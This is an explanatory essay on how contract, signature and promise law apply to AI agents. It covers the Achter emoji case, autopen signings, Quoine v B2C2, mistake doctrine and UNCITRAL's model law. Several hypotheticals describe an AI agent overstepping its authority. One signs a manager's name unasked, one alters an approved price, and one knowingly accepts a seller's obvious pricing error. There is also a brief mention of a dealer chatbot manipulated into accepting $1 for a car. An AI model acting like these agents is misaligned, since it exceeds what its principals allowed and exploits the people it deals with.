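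Achter testified that his thumbs-up meant only that the photograph had arrived. The trial judge asked instead what a reasonable bystander who knew the background would have understood. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's case summary in *Achter Land & Cattle Ltd. v. South West Terminal Ltd* (2025), Achter had approved earlier contracts by texting "yup", "okay" or "looks good", so a bystander who knew this would have taken the thumbs-up to mean yes.

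On appeal, two of the three judges agreed that Achter had also signed, and held that his signature was the emoji together with the data that identified his phone. Leurer decided whether Achter had shown approval by asking what the bystander would have understood. For identification, he relied on Achter's knowledge and intention that the text would show up as his, which Achter did not dispute. It did not matter whether Achter realised that this would legally count as signing.

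An AI agent that replies "Confirmed" from the firm's purchasing account could satisfy the bystander as easily as Achter did. But unlike Achter, nobody at the firm would know about the particular message. The firm would only have decided earlier to give the agent an account that identifies the firm.

Barrington-Foote, dissenting, agreed that there was a contract but not that Achter had signed it. He argued that if a "yes" from a known phone is enough, the signature requirement becomes meaningless in cases like this one. In his view, to sign is to write one's name or make a distinguishing mark that serves the same purpose. This is closer to what most people mean by signing, but it would offer little protection against software, because an AI agent can add a name to every message automatically, while a person who has to write one may stop to think first.

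The Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear a further appeal in July 2025, so the majority's ruling stands in Saskatchewan.

### A president's autopen

An autopen is a machine that reproduces a person's signature in ink. The US Constitution provides that if the president approves a bill, "he shall sign it", and the White House asked the Justice Department whether a president could do so by autopen. The department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (2005) that the president must make the decision personally but may direct a subordinate to affix the signature.

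The opinion rests on a rule that English courts were applying by 1701, when a judge held that a man could authorise someone else to write his name on a bill of exchange. In 1824 the Attorney General, William Wirt, advised that a Treasury secretary too ill to write could sign with a stamp. Wirt reasoned that a pen could be made of goose quill or metal, and he saw no legal objection to using a stamp as one. But he assumed that the secretary could see well enough to stop anyone from passing off one paper as another.

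Later government lawyers did not require the official to watch the signing, as long as the signature was the official's own "conscious and deliberate act". In 1917 they allowed a commissioner to authorise engraved signatures on bonds that he identified by number or other description. In 1954 they recommended that the president sign a memorandum naming each new US marshal, after which a machine could sign the commissions. In all these cases the intent came from the official's earlier decision.

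The dispute of 2025 and 2026 was about whether Joe Biden had made such a decision. Near the end of his term, his staff used an autopen on clemency documents. Biden said that he had granted all the clemency orally and that staff used the machine because "we're talking about a whole lot of people", according to Poynter (2025). The conservative blog Legal Insurrection (2025), drawing on *New York Times* reporting, describes a staff secretary who wanted written accounts of Biden's oral instructions before anyone used the autopen. But the House Oversight Committee wrote that even an email recording a verbal decision "does not prove that President Biden had made the decision himself", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *What's Next After Trump Voids Biden Autopen Orders?*

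Donald Trump announced on 2 December 2025 that he was terminating the autopen pardons, a claim PolitiFact rated false. Prosecutors never took the matter to a grand jury, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ quietly closes autopen investigation targeting Biden and aides*. After newspapers reported in March 2026 that the investigation had ended, however, the US attorney in charge signalled that it was still open, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *DOJ signals it's still digging into Biden autopen use* (2026).

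The autopen probably matters less for pardons than for bills. PolitiFact cites a 2024 ruling in which a federal appeals court found nothing in the Constitution that requires commutations to be in writing. The validity of Biden's pardons therefore probably depends on whether he or his aides made the decisions, rather than on how the documents were signed.

A signature's appearance is weak evidence of who made the decision. In November 2025, the Justice Department's website carried several pardons by Trump with identical signatures. The administration replaced them within hours, blamed a technical error, and said Trump had signed all the originals himself (Fortune, 2025).

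Biden's pardons for whole groups of people are a harder case. The 1954 memorandum would have named every marshal, but Biden "did not individually approve" these pardons, according to the headline of the Washington Free Beacon's *Revealed*. Working out who qualifies is clerical if a president pardons everyone convicted of a certain offence before a certain date, but if the category is "people who deserve a second chance", whoever draws up the list decides who is pardoned.

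### Three ways to sign for the strip of land

Suppose the AI agent drafts the contract for the strip, puts "Maya Lewis, Purchasing Manager" at the end and waits for approval. Lewis reads it and clicks "Approve", and the agent sends it. Lewis has signed for the firm, using the agent as she would an autopen. Her signature would ordinarily be just as valid if she had approved the contract without reading it. Proskauer expects users to develop that habit as they get used to their agents.

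But Wirt's worry about swapped papers still applies. If the agent changed the price from £20,000 to £22,000 after Lewis clicked, she did not approve the contract that went out. A system can guard against this by computing a digital fingerprint of the approved text and sending only text that matches it.

Now suppose Lewis doesn't want to see each contract, so she tells the agent to sign in her name for any strip beside the hall that costs up to £25,000 on the firm's standard terms. It signs for one at £20,000 while she is on holiday. Like Tear, she knew in advance that her name would go on documents of a certain kind, but unlike Tear, she has never seen this one. A president must decide on each bill personally, but the 1989 Act lets someone else sign on a party's behalf, and a firm can delegate the decision to buy as well as the writing of the name. The firm has probably signed, whether the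 agent counts as someone signing on its behalf or as Lewis's pen.

A strip priced at £30,000 would be outside the instruction and would raise the same questions as the stage lights that cost four times the agent's limit. If Lewis had written "reasonable terms" instead of "standard terms", the agent would be making much of the decision, like the aide who chooses which people deserve a second chance.

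Finally, suppose Lewis has told the agent only to find somewhere for the lorries to turn. It negotiates for the strip, works out that English law requires a signature, and types her name. She never set up a footer or mentioned signing. Pearce could trace Tear's footer to a human's conscious decision to put a name there, but no human made such a decision about her name. It is hard to see how the typed name could be Lewis's personal signature, and in the EU an individual's name could not be any other kind.

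It is less clear whether the firm has signed. One could argue that the firm's use of the software shows an intention to sign, as the UETA drafters reasoned for the intention to contract, because completing a purchase of land includes signing for it. But if the firm's general aim were enough, hardly any contract made by an AI agent could fail for lack of a signature, which is much like Barrington-Foote's complaint about the emoji. This second argument seems stronger for land, where Parliament made the signature a separate condition. A court might still side with a landowner who had no hint that software was involved, since the firm would otherwise benefit from its own agent's initiative.

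Lewis could remove the doubt by reading the contract the next morning and telling the landowner that she stands by it. Wirt thought people make a signature their own by adopting and acknowledging it, even if someone else wrote it.

The name the agent uses also matters. Early American courts often held a deed void if a legal agent had signed it in their own name instead of the principal's. Modern courts accept pseudonyms, but "BuyerBot" alone doesn't identify anyone who could owe £20,000. "BuyerBot, for and on behalf of" the firm at least identifies the buyer, and it doesn't suggest that Lewis has seen the contract.

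### Acts that need more than a signature

The contract only obliges the landowner to transfer the strip. The transfer itself must be a deed, and in England an individual must normally sign a deed in front of a witness, who also signs.

An English statute of 1677 set such rules for wills of land. Someone else could sign for the maker, but only in the maker's presence and at their express direction, and three or four witnesses also had to sign. The modern rule requires two witnesses, who must be present together when the maker signs or acknowledges the signature.

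The Office of Legal Counsel says the maker's presence is a means of control. In an 1848 case it cites, the court held that what someone does in your presence, in your name and at your direction is your own act. If they do it elsewhere, you can only trust that they followed your directions. A paralysed woman could therefore plausibly sign her will with a robotic pen she directs and watches. If an AI agent signed a new will overnight because she had once told it to keep her affairs up to date, the will would fail, even if it matched her wishes.

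Witnesses to a will matter because its maker is usually dead by the time anyone disputes it, and a court needs people who can describe who signed and whether anyone was pressuring her. A witness who notices something wrong can also refuse to sign, and can answer a lawyer's questions about it later. A camera can do neither, though it might record the signing better than a witness remembers it. An AI agent might learn to notice signs of pressure, but it could not testify under oath.

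A notary checks a signer's identity and certifies that they signed or acknowledged the document. UETA lets notaries sign electronically, but in the drafters' example the notary is still in the room with the buyer. Many American states now accept a live video call instead. Either way, a human signer has to appear. An AI agent with Lewis's passwords could prove only that it had them, and a notary's job is to make sure nobody relies on that kind of proof alone.

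Sworn statements can't be approved as a class, as contracts can. A firm that signs a contract commits itself to doing something, and it can commit itself to terms that nobody there has read. But a person who signs an affidavit vouches that its contents are true, and can go to prison for lying. In the American "robo-signing" scandal of 2010, employees of mortgage companies had signed thousands of affidavits by hand about loans they had not checked, so they did not know what they were swearing to.

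If the purchase of the strip led to a lawsuit, the AI agent might have the only full record of the negotiations. Lewis could swear that the log came from the firm's system and that nobody had altered it, but she would have no first-hand knowledge that the landowner had agreed to £20,000.

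## Contracts whose terms no person has read

Lewis's lack of first-hand knowledge would make her a poor witness to the deal, but there could still be a deal. For most purchases, English and American law require only an offer, an acceptance and something of value from each side, such as chairs and money. An offer is a proposal definite enough that the other side only has to say yes. An acceptance is agreement to that proposal without changes.

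### Agreement judged from the outside

Courts decide whether two sides agreed by asking what a reasonable person would have understood from their outward behaviour, the same test that made the farmer's thumbs-up a yes. *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law* (Holder and McDonald, 2026) traces the English test to *Smith v Hughes*, an 1871 case in which a racehorse trainer agreed to buy oats after his manager had seen a sample, then refused them because they were new and he had wanted old ones. The judges held that the trainer's mistaken belief that the oats were old would not free him from the contract, even if the seller knew of it. He would be free only if the seller knew he thought he was being promised old oats.

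The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a contract depends on "the agreement of two sets of external signs", a line Hoffman quotes in *Agentic...Zombies?*. If that were the whole test, an AI agent's "We accept" would count as much as a manager's.

Toomey (2026), in *Zombies, AI, and the "Objective" Theory of Contracts*, thinks this reasoning treats too many exchanges as contracts. Suppose one language model offers 1,000 widgets for $1,000 and another accepts, and neither works for anyone who wants widgets. An onlooker would see an agreement, but Toomey can find no reason for a court to enforce it. He concludes that the outward test is a rule of evidence. Courts rely on what people said and did because it is the best proof of what they meant, and because people have reasons to lie about their intentions afterwards.

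Hoffman mostly accepts the theory but points out that no such case will reach a court. Real disputes will involve a firm that wanted chairs and a supplier that has loaded them onto a lorry, which gives a court an ordinary reason to enforce the deal. Hoffman also notes that American courts consider what people thought. A person who wants to enforce a bargain must have believed that it existed and had reasonable grounds for that belief. A supplier that leaves its sales to software might struggle to show this.

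### Two AI agents agree on a price

Suppose the supplier does leave its sales to an AI agent, and the two systems haggle before they settle on £60 a chair.

| Step | What happens | What it counts as in English law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The supplier's website lists the chair at £70 | Usually an invitation to make offers, since the supplier may not have 500 in stock |
| 2 | The firm's agent asks for a price for 500 | An enquiry |
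| 3 | The supplier's agent proposes £65, with delivery on Friday | An offer |
| 4 | The firm's agent proposes £55 | A rejection of £65 and a new offer |
| 5 | The supplier's agent proposes £60 on its standard terms | A rejection of £55 and a new offer |
| 6 | The firm's agent clicks "I agree" and emails its acceptance | An acceptance, which makes the contract when it reaches the supplier's system |
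| 7 | The supplier's agent sends a confirmation that adds a monthly charge for late payment | A proposal to change the contract, which the firm can refuse |

Either side could have withdrawn at any point before step 6. After step 4, the firm's agent could not have accepted the £65 offer, because its own proposal of £55 had ended it. Software that treats every price in the conversation as still available would get this wrong.

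The price is clear by step 6, but the other terms may not be. Patel (2026) points out in *Contracting By Agent* that the terms of a merchant, a marketplace and a payment company may all apply to one purchase, and that the buyer may have seen none of them. One of Patel's examples is a household agent that buys a replacement product whose terms turn the purchase into a recurring subscription.

American courts usually enforce standard online terms, partly because the customer had a chance to read them before clicking. Patel thinks this reason is weaker when the customer never saw the checkout page, though courts will still hesitate to strike out standard terms. Patel's argument seems stronger for a household than for a firm, which could have told its agent to stop and show somebody the terms. Hoffman imagines a purchasing agent that makes 12,000 purchases over a weekend and, because of a configuration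 error, accepts a clause requiring its firm to cover suppliers' losses. On Monday the staff unpack the goods and pay the invoices as usual. The firm may have ratified the clause by keeping the benefit of the purchases.

### The argument from vague instructions

A more radical objection would undo the price as well as the small print. Scholz (2017), in *Algorithmic Contracts*, is concerned with "black box" algorithms, whose workings people cannot follow before they run and often cannot reconstruct afterwards. Under contract law as it stood, she argued, the case for enforcing their bargains was weak. Her argument has four premises:

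1. A contract requires each party to show an intention to be bound by particular terms. A general wish to make some contract or other is not enough.
2. A company that sets a black-box algorithm to work shows only that it wants the algorithm to choose terms.
3. If its instructions were vague, they do not express an intention to accept the terms that the algorithm then chose.
4. No person made a later choice that could fill the gap, and the law does not treat a machine's choice as equivalent to a conscious one.

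The company therefore never agreed to those terms. The conference firm's instruction to find seats for the hall seems to be the kind of vague instruction Scholz meant.

One objection is that people constantly take on obligations they have not read. Scholz considers a version by the legal scholar Randy Barnett, who holds that someone who clicks through a standard form consents to be legally bound by whatever it contains, within reasonable limits. On this view, the customer has decided that reading the form isn't worth the time. Scholz answers that the terms the customer hasn't read are definite, whereas nobody can look up what a black-box algorithm will do.

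That was true of the chairs when the manager set up the agent, but no longer by the time the agent accepted. The supplier's terms were then on a web page and its price was in an email. Anyone at the firm could have read both, but the firm had set up the purchase so that nobody would. This goes further than the ignorance Barnett describes, since the manager skipped the price as well as the small print, but it is the same kind of choice.

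The third premise has a deeper problem, because the outward test depends on what the firm appeared to the supplier to intend. The supplier never saw the manager's instructions. It saw a message accepting 500 chairs at £60, which is not vague. Scholz could reply that the message came from the algorithm and not the firm, but the statutes on electronic agents already settle that question of attribution.

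Scholz also compares the user's commitment to an illusory promise, one that does not bind the person who makes it. But once the agent had accepted, the firm had to take the chairs and pay for them.

If vague instructions prevented a contract, a firm would also have a reason to give them, because it could later keep the bargains it liked and disown the others. Hoffman gives this risk as a reason to enforce these contracts.

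To keep the contracts from failing, Scholz proposed that courts treat the algorithm as a "constructive agent", whose bargains the company has authorised or ratified, but not as a person. In a summary on Oxford Law Blogs (2018), she applied this to dealings between businesses. The proposal would limit what the company had agreed to, but it would also bring back the disputes about authority that arose over the stage lights.

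The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports the view of a commentator, Oliver, that anyone who sets up an AI program to make contracts is making an open offer to deal on whatever terms the program proposes. He prefers this analysis to one based on agency. An essay from the University of Ottawa rejects that kind of analysis. It argues that the owner of a ticket machine knows what the machine is offering, but the user of a contracting bot does not know when the bot will make an offer or what will be in it.

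Oliver's theory can accommodate this, because an offer to buy at whatever price the agent names becomes definite when the agent names one. Its weakness is that "whatever terms" sets no limit. Gilbert + Tobin also describe a man who got a General Motors dealer's chatbot to accept $1 for a new car. An open offer on any terms would cover that sale, though the buyer plainly knew that no dealer meant to sell at that price.

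### *Quoine v B2C2*

The Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is the fullest judicial treatment of a price that no person chose at the time of the trade. Quoine ran an exchange on which customers traded cryptocurrencies, including ether for bitcoin. It also traded there itself so that customers always had someone to deal with, and by its own estimate it made about 98% of the trades made for that purpose. Software called the Quoter Program collected prices from other exchanges and placed Quoine's orders.

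On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the Quoter Program. The program lost its access to outside prices and stopped placing ether-for-bitcoin orders. Nobody noticed because someone had switched off the relevant warning. The existing orders ran down over the next six days.

B2C2, a trading company, used software designed by its director, Maxime Boonen. The software normally calculated prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Boonen had foreseen that there might be too few orders, so he added a fallback price, the "deep price", to keep the program running. He first set it at a very high number of bitcoin for one ether, then cut it to 50 and finally to 10, compared with a market rate of about 0.04.

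On the night of 19 April, Quoine's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether from the exchange could no longer cover their loans. It automatically placed orders for them to buy ether at the best price available. With hardly anyone else left in the market, that was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the going rate.

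Boonen saw the trades in the morning and sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled them, and B2C2 sued. Quoine's terms of use described a completed order as irreversible. A notice on its website allowed Quoine to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that this clause was not part of the contract because Quoine had not given users sufficient notice of it.

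All five judges agreed that the buyers and B2C2 had made contracts, subject to the question of mistake. The majority found that each contract was formed when one algorithm accepted the other's offer, although nobody knew of the trades or their terms. They drew on a 2007 English decision about software that issued insurance policies automatically. The insurers had set the criteria in advance, and the judge held them to policies they did not yet know about.

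The dispute was therefore about mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void at common law if one party was mistaken about a term and the other party actually knew of the mistake. If the other party should have known but did not, a court can still set the contract aside under equity, a more flexible body of rules, but only if that party also behaved unconscionably.

Quoine argued that if the traders had met face to face that night, B2C2 would have seen at once that something was wrong. Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, for the majority, called this scenario "wholly artificial", because the parties had chosen to deal through software and had not bargained for a final chance to review the result. Both programs were deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, so the majority traced the output back to the programmer.

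Under the majority's test, a court asks whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and whether he was acting to take advantage of this. The test covers the period from the programming to the moment of the contract, so a programmer also fails if he learns of a mistake later and lets the program run on to profit from it. Boonen passed because he had thought a sale at the deep price unlikely, and had chosen the figure mainly to keep his software working and protect his company. The majority thought his email showed genuine surprise.

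They also held that the buyers had made no mistake about a term. The buyers had ordered at the best available price and got it. Their only mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly.

Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, dissented, describing computers as "outworkers, not overlords". He argued that the majority's approach required Boonen to have foreseen the particular breakdown, or to have believed that every sale at his fallback price must be a mistake. Mance would have asked what any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances of the trades would have thought, and the answer was in Boonen's email. He would have let Quoine undo the trades in equity, since nobody suggested that this would harm B2C2 or an outsider.

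The majority's answer is somewhat persuasive for professional traders, who could have programmed a price limit or agreed on a right to cancel. But the majority gave great weight to what Boonen was thinking when he typed a number long before the trades, and very little to his recognising the error as soon as he saw it.

### When nobody chose the number

Suppose the supplier's AI agent offers the 500 chairs at £6 each instead of £60. The conference firm's agent has seen quotes of £55 to £65 from other suppliers. It writes in its log that £6 is probably an error, and accepts the offer two seconds later.

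No one behind this order is comparable to Boonen, the programmer in *Quoine*. The engineers who trained the model had never heard of the supplier, and the manager had asked only for seats. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop for programs that could be said to have "a mind of their own", and the majority on appeal limited their reasoning to deterministic programs.

The majority's method worked because a person had chosen the number 10 and could be asked why. Determinism is therefore not quite the right test, since a developer could set an AI agent to give the same answer to the same input every time without anyone foreseeing this order.

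Part of their test would still be useful. If the manager had told the agent to look for pricing errors and buy before the seller noticed, the supplier could get relief even if nobody foresaw this particular error, because the firm had set out to exploit errors of that type. The supplier could also get relief if the manager saw the £6 offer on her phone and let the agent continue. But if the agent took advantage of the error without any such instruction and no human at the firm knew about it, the supplier would get no relief. Two commentators quoted in the judgment, Low and Mik, had warned that strictly requiring human knowledge at the time of contracting could exempt anyone who trades by algorithm from the law of mistake.

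A court could instead treat the agent's log as showing what the firm knew. That is attractive here because the log is so explicit. It would work less well with an agent that kept no notes, or whose notes did not reflect what produced the order. It would also give firms a reason to use software that records less.

Mance's question avoids these problems. Any reasonable buyer with those other quotes would have realised that £6 was an error, whatever was in the log and however the software worked. The drawback is that judges would have to decide when a price is too good to be true. That is easy at a tenth of the market price and hard at two-thirds of it, but judges already face this difficulty when both sides are human.

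### England and Australia

English courts may be less generous to the mistaken party than Mance. They can refuse to enforce an offer that the buyer must have realised was a slip. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), sellers of hare skins mistakenly quoted a price per pound instead of per piece, and the judge held that the buyer could not reasonably have thought they meant it. But according to the Singapore Court of Appeal, the English authorities on balance suggest that courts have no separate power in equity to set a contract aside for one side's mistake.

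English law also gives no relief for a mistake about the facts behind a price, as opposed to the price itself. In *Statoil* (2008), a company settled a claim for too little because its employee had the wrong date for a ship's unloading. The court upheld the settlement even though the other side had noticed the mistake and kept quiet.

This distinction is hard to apply to an AI agent. If the supplier's agent settled on £60 but dropped a zero, the mistake was about a term, as with the hare skins. If it misread a cost sheet and calculated that £6 would be profitable, the mistake was about a fact, as in *Statoil*, and the supplier might have to deliver even if the firm's managers had known about the mistake. It may be impossible to establish which happened, and the difference seems a poor basis for deciding a £27,000 dispute.

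Australian courts have more room to release a party who made a mistake. In *Taylor v Johnson* (1983), a landowner sold about ten acres for $15,000, believing the price was $15,000 an acre. The buyer believed the landowner was seriously mistaken about the price or the value, and Australia's High Court let her out of the contract in equity. The decision still depended on what a human buyer believed and did, so an Australian judge would also have to decide whose belief matters when the buyer is software.

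Gilbert + Tobin think that Australian law can find the necessary intention behind a pre-programmed algorithm, but they ask whether an AI that sets terms by its own judgement extends the idea too far. They report that the Australian Treasury saw no need for an AI-specific consumer statute but noted that AI agents might require further review.

Much of this is prediction. Holder and McDonald wrote in January 2026 that English courts had not developed distinct principles for breaches of contract by AI. Neither they nor Patel, who wrote about American law in April, cites a decision on a contract that an AI agent concluded. The closest ruling that commentators discuss is the 2024 one against Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a customer wrong information about refunds but did not negotiate anything.

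### Two statutory remedies

Legislatures can also write a rule for such cases, such as Article 8 of UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting. UNCITRAL made the article optional because some thought that existing law was enough and that a special rule might interfere with it. The article starts from the principle that whoever uses an automated system bears the risk of what the system does. As an exception, the other side may not rely on an action if the user "could not reasonably have expected" it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

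Suppose the £6 offer were made in dollars, at the firm's Chicago hall, and Illinois had enacted article 8. The seller's AI agent offers 500 chairs at $6 each, for a total of $3,000 instead of $30,000, and the firm's agent accepts.

The seller first has to show that it could not reasonably have expected its agent to quote $6. Article 8 is about the particular action, and a seller can expect occasional errors without expecting this one. The firm might answer that everyone knows AI agents make mistakes. Gilbert + Tobin remark that the unexpected is to be expected of AI, and they cite a study in which shopping agents paid well over the user's maximum budget about 10% of the time. But if general awareness of errors were enough to rule out article 8, the article would hardly ever apply to the systems that UNCITRAL mainly wrote it for.

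The second condition can be met even if nobody at the firm was awake. UNCITRAL explains that it is enough if a reasonable person in the same situation would have known. With other quotes at around $60, such a person would have known, so the firm could not rely on the offer and there would be no contract. The firm would not owe $30,000 either, because nobody had accepted that price. If the seller's agent had quoted $48, the firm could reasonably have taken it for a bulk discount, and the seller would have to deliver for $24,000.

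The first of the three rules in Section 10 of UETA, which is in force in Illinois, concerns security procedures. If the two sides agreed on a way to detect errors and only one used it, that side can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by using it too. The section applies to a change or error "in a transmission between parties", according to the West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error*. That phrase seems to describe a message garbled on the way, and it fits poorly with a price that the seller's agent chose before sending anything.

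The second rule, as worded in the New Jersey Statutes, protects an individual who makes an error "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person", if that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The individual must also report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have benefited from them. Contracts cannot exclude this rule, as the D.C. Code (2001) confirms. It doesn't help the chair seller, because the seller is a company and its own software made the error.

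Under the third rule, the ordinary law of mistake governs everything else. Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* sets out the usual American test. The mistake must concern a basic assumption of the contract and seriously affect the exchange, and the mistaken party must not bear the risk of it. The other side must also have had reason to know of the mistake, unless enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. At $6 a chair, the seller would probably succeed, as it would under article 8, though it is uncertain whether the seller bears the risk. Stern and Greenwood ask whether the unreliability of AI agents is so well known that people accept the risk by using one.

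They also suggest that the second rule lets customers reverse purchases when their own shopping agent gets an order wrong. The statute's wording does not fit that reading well. Suppose a woman wants five dining chairs. If she types 55 into a shop's chatbot and it takes the order without asking her to confirm, she made the error herself while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent. If she asks her own AI agent for five and it orders 55, the agent made the error, and she never dealt with the shop's software.

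Article 8 has the opposite gap. UNCITRAL excludes typing errors by people and covers what automated systems do unexpectedly.

| What went wrong | Article 8, if enacted | UETA section 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The seller's agent quotes $6 instead of $60 | The buyer can't rely on the offer | The law of mistake applies, and the seller probably escapes |
| The seller's agent quotes $48 instead of $60 | The seller has to deliver | The law of mistake applies, and the seller probably has to deliver |
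| A woman types 55 instead of 5 into a shop's chatbot | Does not apply | She can cancel if the chatbot gave her no chance to correct the order |
| Her own agent orders 55 instead of 5 | She can cancel only if the shop should have known | The law of mistake applies, with much the same result |

In the last row, a shop that sells to restaurants would have no reason to question an order for 55 chairs, so the woman would probably have to pay. A shop that knew it was delivering to a small flat might have to take them back. Stern and Greenwood recommend that providers of shopping agents let customers review each order before it becomes final. That would let the woman catch the 50 extra chairs, provided she reviews the order herself rather than having her agent approve it.

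## Whether an AI agent can promise

A court can decide who pays for the 50 extra chairs without asking whether the software that ordered them agreed to anything. Promises are harder to handle this way, because people promise each other lifts, phone calls and favours that no court would enforce, and no statute determines who made those promises.

Suppose that on the morning after the sale, the supplier's AI agent sends Maya Lewis, the conference firm's purchasing manager, an email containing these sentences:

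- "I promise to write to you by noon on Thursday if the lorry is running late."
- "We promise to replace any chair that breaks within two years."
- "We promise to take away your old chairs for nothing."

The supplier's director decided on the two-year replacements and told the agent to mention them to customers, but nobody at the supplier decided anything about old chairs. The lorry case is about whether an AI agent can promise for itself. The broken chairs case is about whether the agent can convey its deployer's promise, and the old chairs case is about whether its words can bind the deployer when nobody there meant to promise.

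The case of the broken chairs is easy because the director made a decision and chose a way of telling customers about it. The agent delivered the promise as a postman delivers a letter, so even someone who thinks software can never promise can accept that the director's promise reached Lewis. The case is harder if the agent changes "two years" to "three", because the director never decided on the third year.

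### Where the obligation comes from

Whether the agent can promise to write on Thursday depends on what makes promises binding. David Hume thought that creating an obligation through a form of words and an intention was as mysterious as transubstantiation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), philosophers have offered four main types of explanation.

Some say that people have a normative power to bind themselves, which resembles the legal power to accept an offer but does not depend on a legal rule. Joseph Raz thought people have this power because it is valuable to them in helping them cooperate and giving them more control over their lives. David Owens emphasises its value to the person who receives the promise. If you promise me a lift home, I gain the authority to require you to drive me, and Owens thinks people often want such authority for its own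 sake.

By Raz's reasoning, an AI agent has no power to promise unless it has a life of its own to control. Owens's reasoning is more favourable to AI promises, because Lewis may want a say over the Thursday email whoever sends it. But a say over a machine that can't recognise anyone's claims is only control, and the supplier, not Lewis, has that control.

In *If You Do Have the Power to Promise*, Murphy denies that anyone has the power to promise apart from social rules. He objects to Raz's step from "it would be good if people had this power" to "people have this power". Legislators can reason this way because they can enact the rules they find desirable, which moral philosophers can't do.

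In Murphy's example, two farmers agree on a Sunday that Kurt will work on Bert's farm the next day and Bert will return the favour on Tuesday. That evening Kurt learns that his nephew can help him instead, and he calls off the deal before Bert could make other arrangements. Bert is no worse off than he was that morning. Murphy argues that if we consider only these two people, nothing makes it desirable for the deal to bind Kurt. The benefits of binding deals appear only when we consider a whole society in which people make and keep promises.

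Owens could answer that Bert has lost his say over what Kurt does on Monday. Murphy replies only that he doesn't think he himself has an interest in such authority, which won't persuade people who think they do. But his objection to Raz's inference is strong, and it applies to software too. It would be convenient if AI agents could promise, but that doesn't show that they can.

Conventionalists, including Murphy, think that promising depends on a social practice. On John Rawls's account, the practice's central rule is that anyone who says "I promise to do X" in suitable circumstances must do X unless they have an excuse. He thought we must follow this rule if the practice is just and we have voluntarily accepted its benefits, because breaking a promise is then a kind of free-riding. People could extend the practice to software, just as they count a chess program's castling as a valid move.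 But Rawls's reason for keeping promises applies only to those who benefit from the practice. An AI agent with no interests cannot benefit, so it could make a promise that counts under the practice without being morally obliged to keep it.

Expectation theorists think that breaking a promise is wrong because of what the promisor led the other person to expect. Under T. M. Scanlon's Principle F, the speaker must intentionally lead the hearer to expect something, know that the hearer wants assurance of it, and aim to provide that assurance. The hearer must know all this, and must also know that the speaker intends them to know it. So the agent has promised Lewis an email only if it knows what she wants and what she knows. Judith Jarvis Thomson describes a promise more simply, as an invitation to rely on the speaker, and Lewis may well accept the invitation by not checking on the lorry herself.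 Critics object that these theories can't distinguish promising from advising or warning. The problem is worse with software, because people also plan around output that isn't a promise, such as a weather forecast.

On Margaret Gilbert's theory, the promisor and promisee jointly commit themselves to a decision that one of them will do something. De Kenessey's *Promises as Proposals in Joint Practical Deliberation* defends a similar view, on which a promise is a proposal for a joint decision that takes effect unless the other person successfully challenges it. Someone who has made such a decision is disposed to take the steps it requires, to avoid doing anything incompatible with it, and to treat the matter as settled. Software could have these dispositions, so this is probably the theory on which an AI agent comes closest to promising. But on De Kenessey's view the parties also try to decide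 on the basis of reasons they share, and it is unclear what reasons Lewis and the supplier's software could share.

### The sceptical argument

Sceptics can argue as follows, without choosing between the four theories:

1. Someone who promises intends to bind themselves to another person.
2. The other person can hold them to it.
3. A language model has no such intention, and nobody can hold it to anything.
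4. So a language model that outputs "I promise" has not promised.

Either the missing intention or the missing accountability would be enough to conclude that an AI agent cannot promise. Lying promises are consistent with the intention requirement, because a liar intends to take on the obligation even though he doesn't intend to meet it.

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) rely on accountability, though they write about asserting rather than promising. They argue that assertion is a social practice with norms, so an entity can assert something only if those it deals with can sanction it. In a passage quoted in Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, they say this might require that listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. They think current systems fail the last condition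 because these systems have no interests, so nothing can be good or bad for them.

Promising seems to need accountability even more than asserting does. A stranger's directions to the station can be useful even if you will never see the stranger again, but a promise that nobody could ever hold the speaker to is little more useful than a forecast.

Tiehen makes the argument from intention in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026), which covers promises as well as assertions. Tiehen assumes that a speaker must intend to affect the hearer by getting the hearer to recognise that intention. This takes a theory of mind, an understanding of how beliefs, desires and intentions cause behaviour. But according to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, no system can learn about causes from statistical associations alone.

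Tiehen illustrates Pearl's claim with old church records from Murcia, Spain. The probability of rain on a given day was 71% higher if the local church had prayed for it in the previous month. We can't tell from the records alone whether prayer brings rain or whether droughts prompt prayer and eventually end in rain anyway. Tiehen thinks language models have the same problem with minds, because they have learned which words go together but not what causes what.

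The main evidence against this is that language models do well on tests of theory of mind. GPT-4, a 2023 model, got 93% of questions involving six layers of thoughts about thoughts right, while humans got 82%. Tiehen replies that a model could do this by learning the statistics of words such as "believe". That is possible, but Pearl's claim is about systems that learn only from observation. Developers also train AI agents by letting them act and scoring the results, and an agent that runs a command to see what happens is experimenting. Tiehen also concedes that the argument may fail if speech acts don't require thoughts about other thoughts. The argument from accountability seems stronger, since it doesn't depend on how a model learned what it knows.

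*On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (Monti, 2026) draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that speakers implicitly claim to be sincere. Monti argues that a chatbot has no inner states to be sincere about. A liar's promise still binds him because he claims to be sincere, but on this view a chatbot can't even make that claim. The argument is more convincing when a chatbot says it is sad than when it says it will send an email. Habermas tests sincerity by whether people's actions match the states of mind they claim to have, and Lewis can at least check what the agent does on Thursday.

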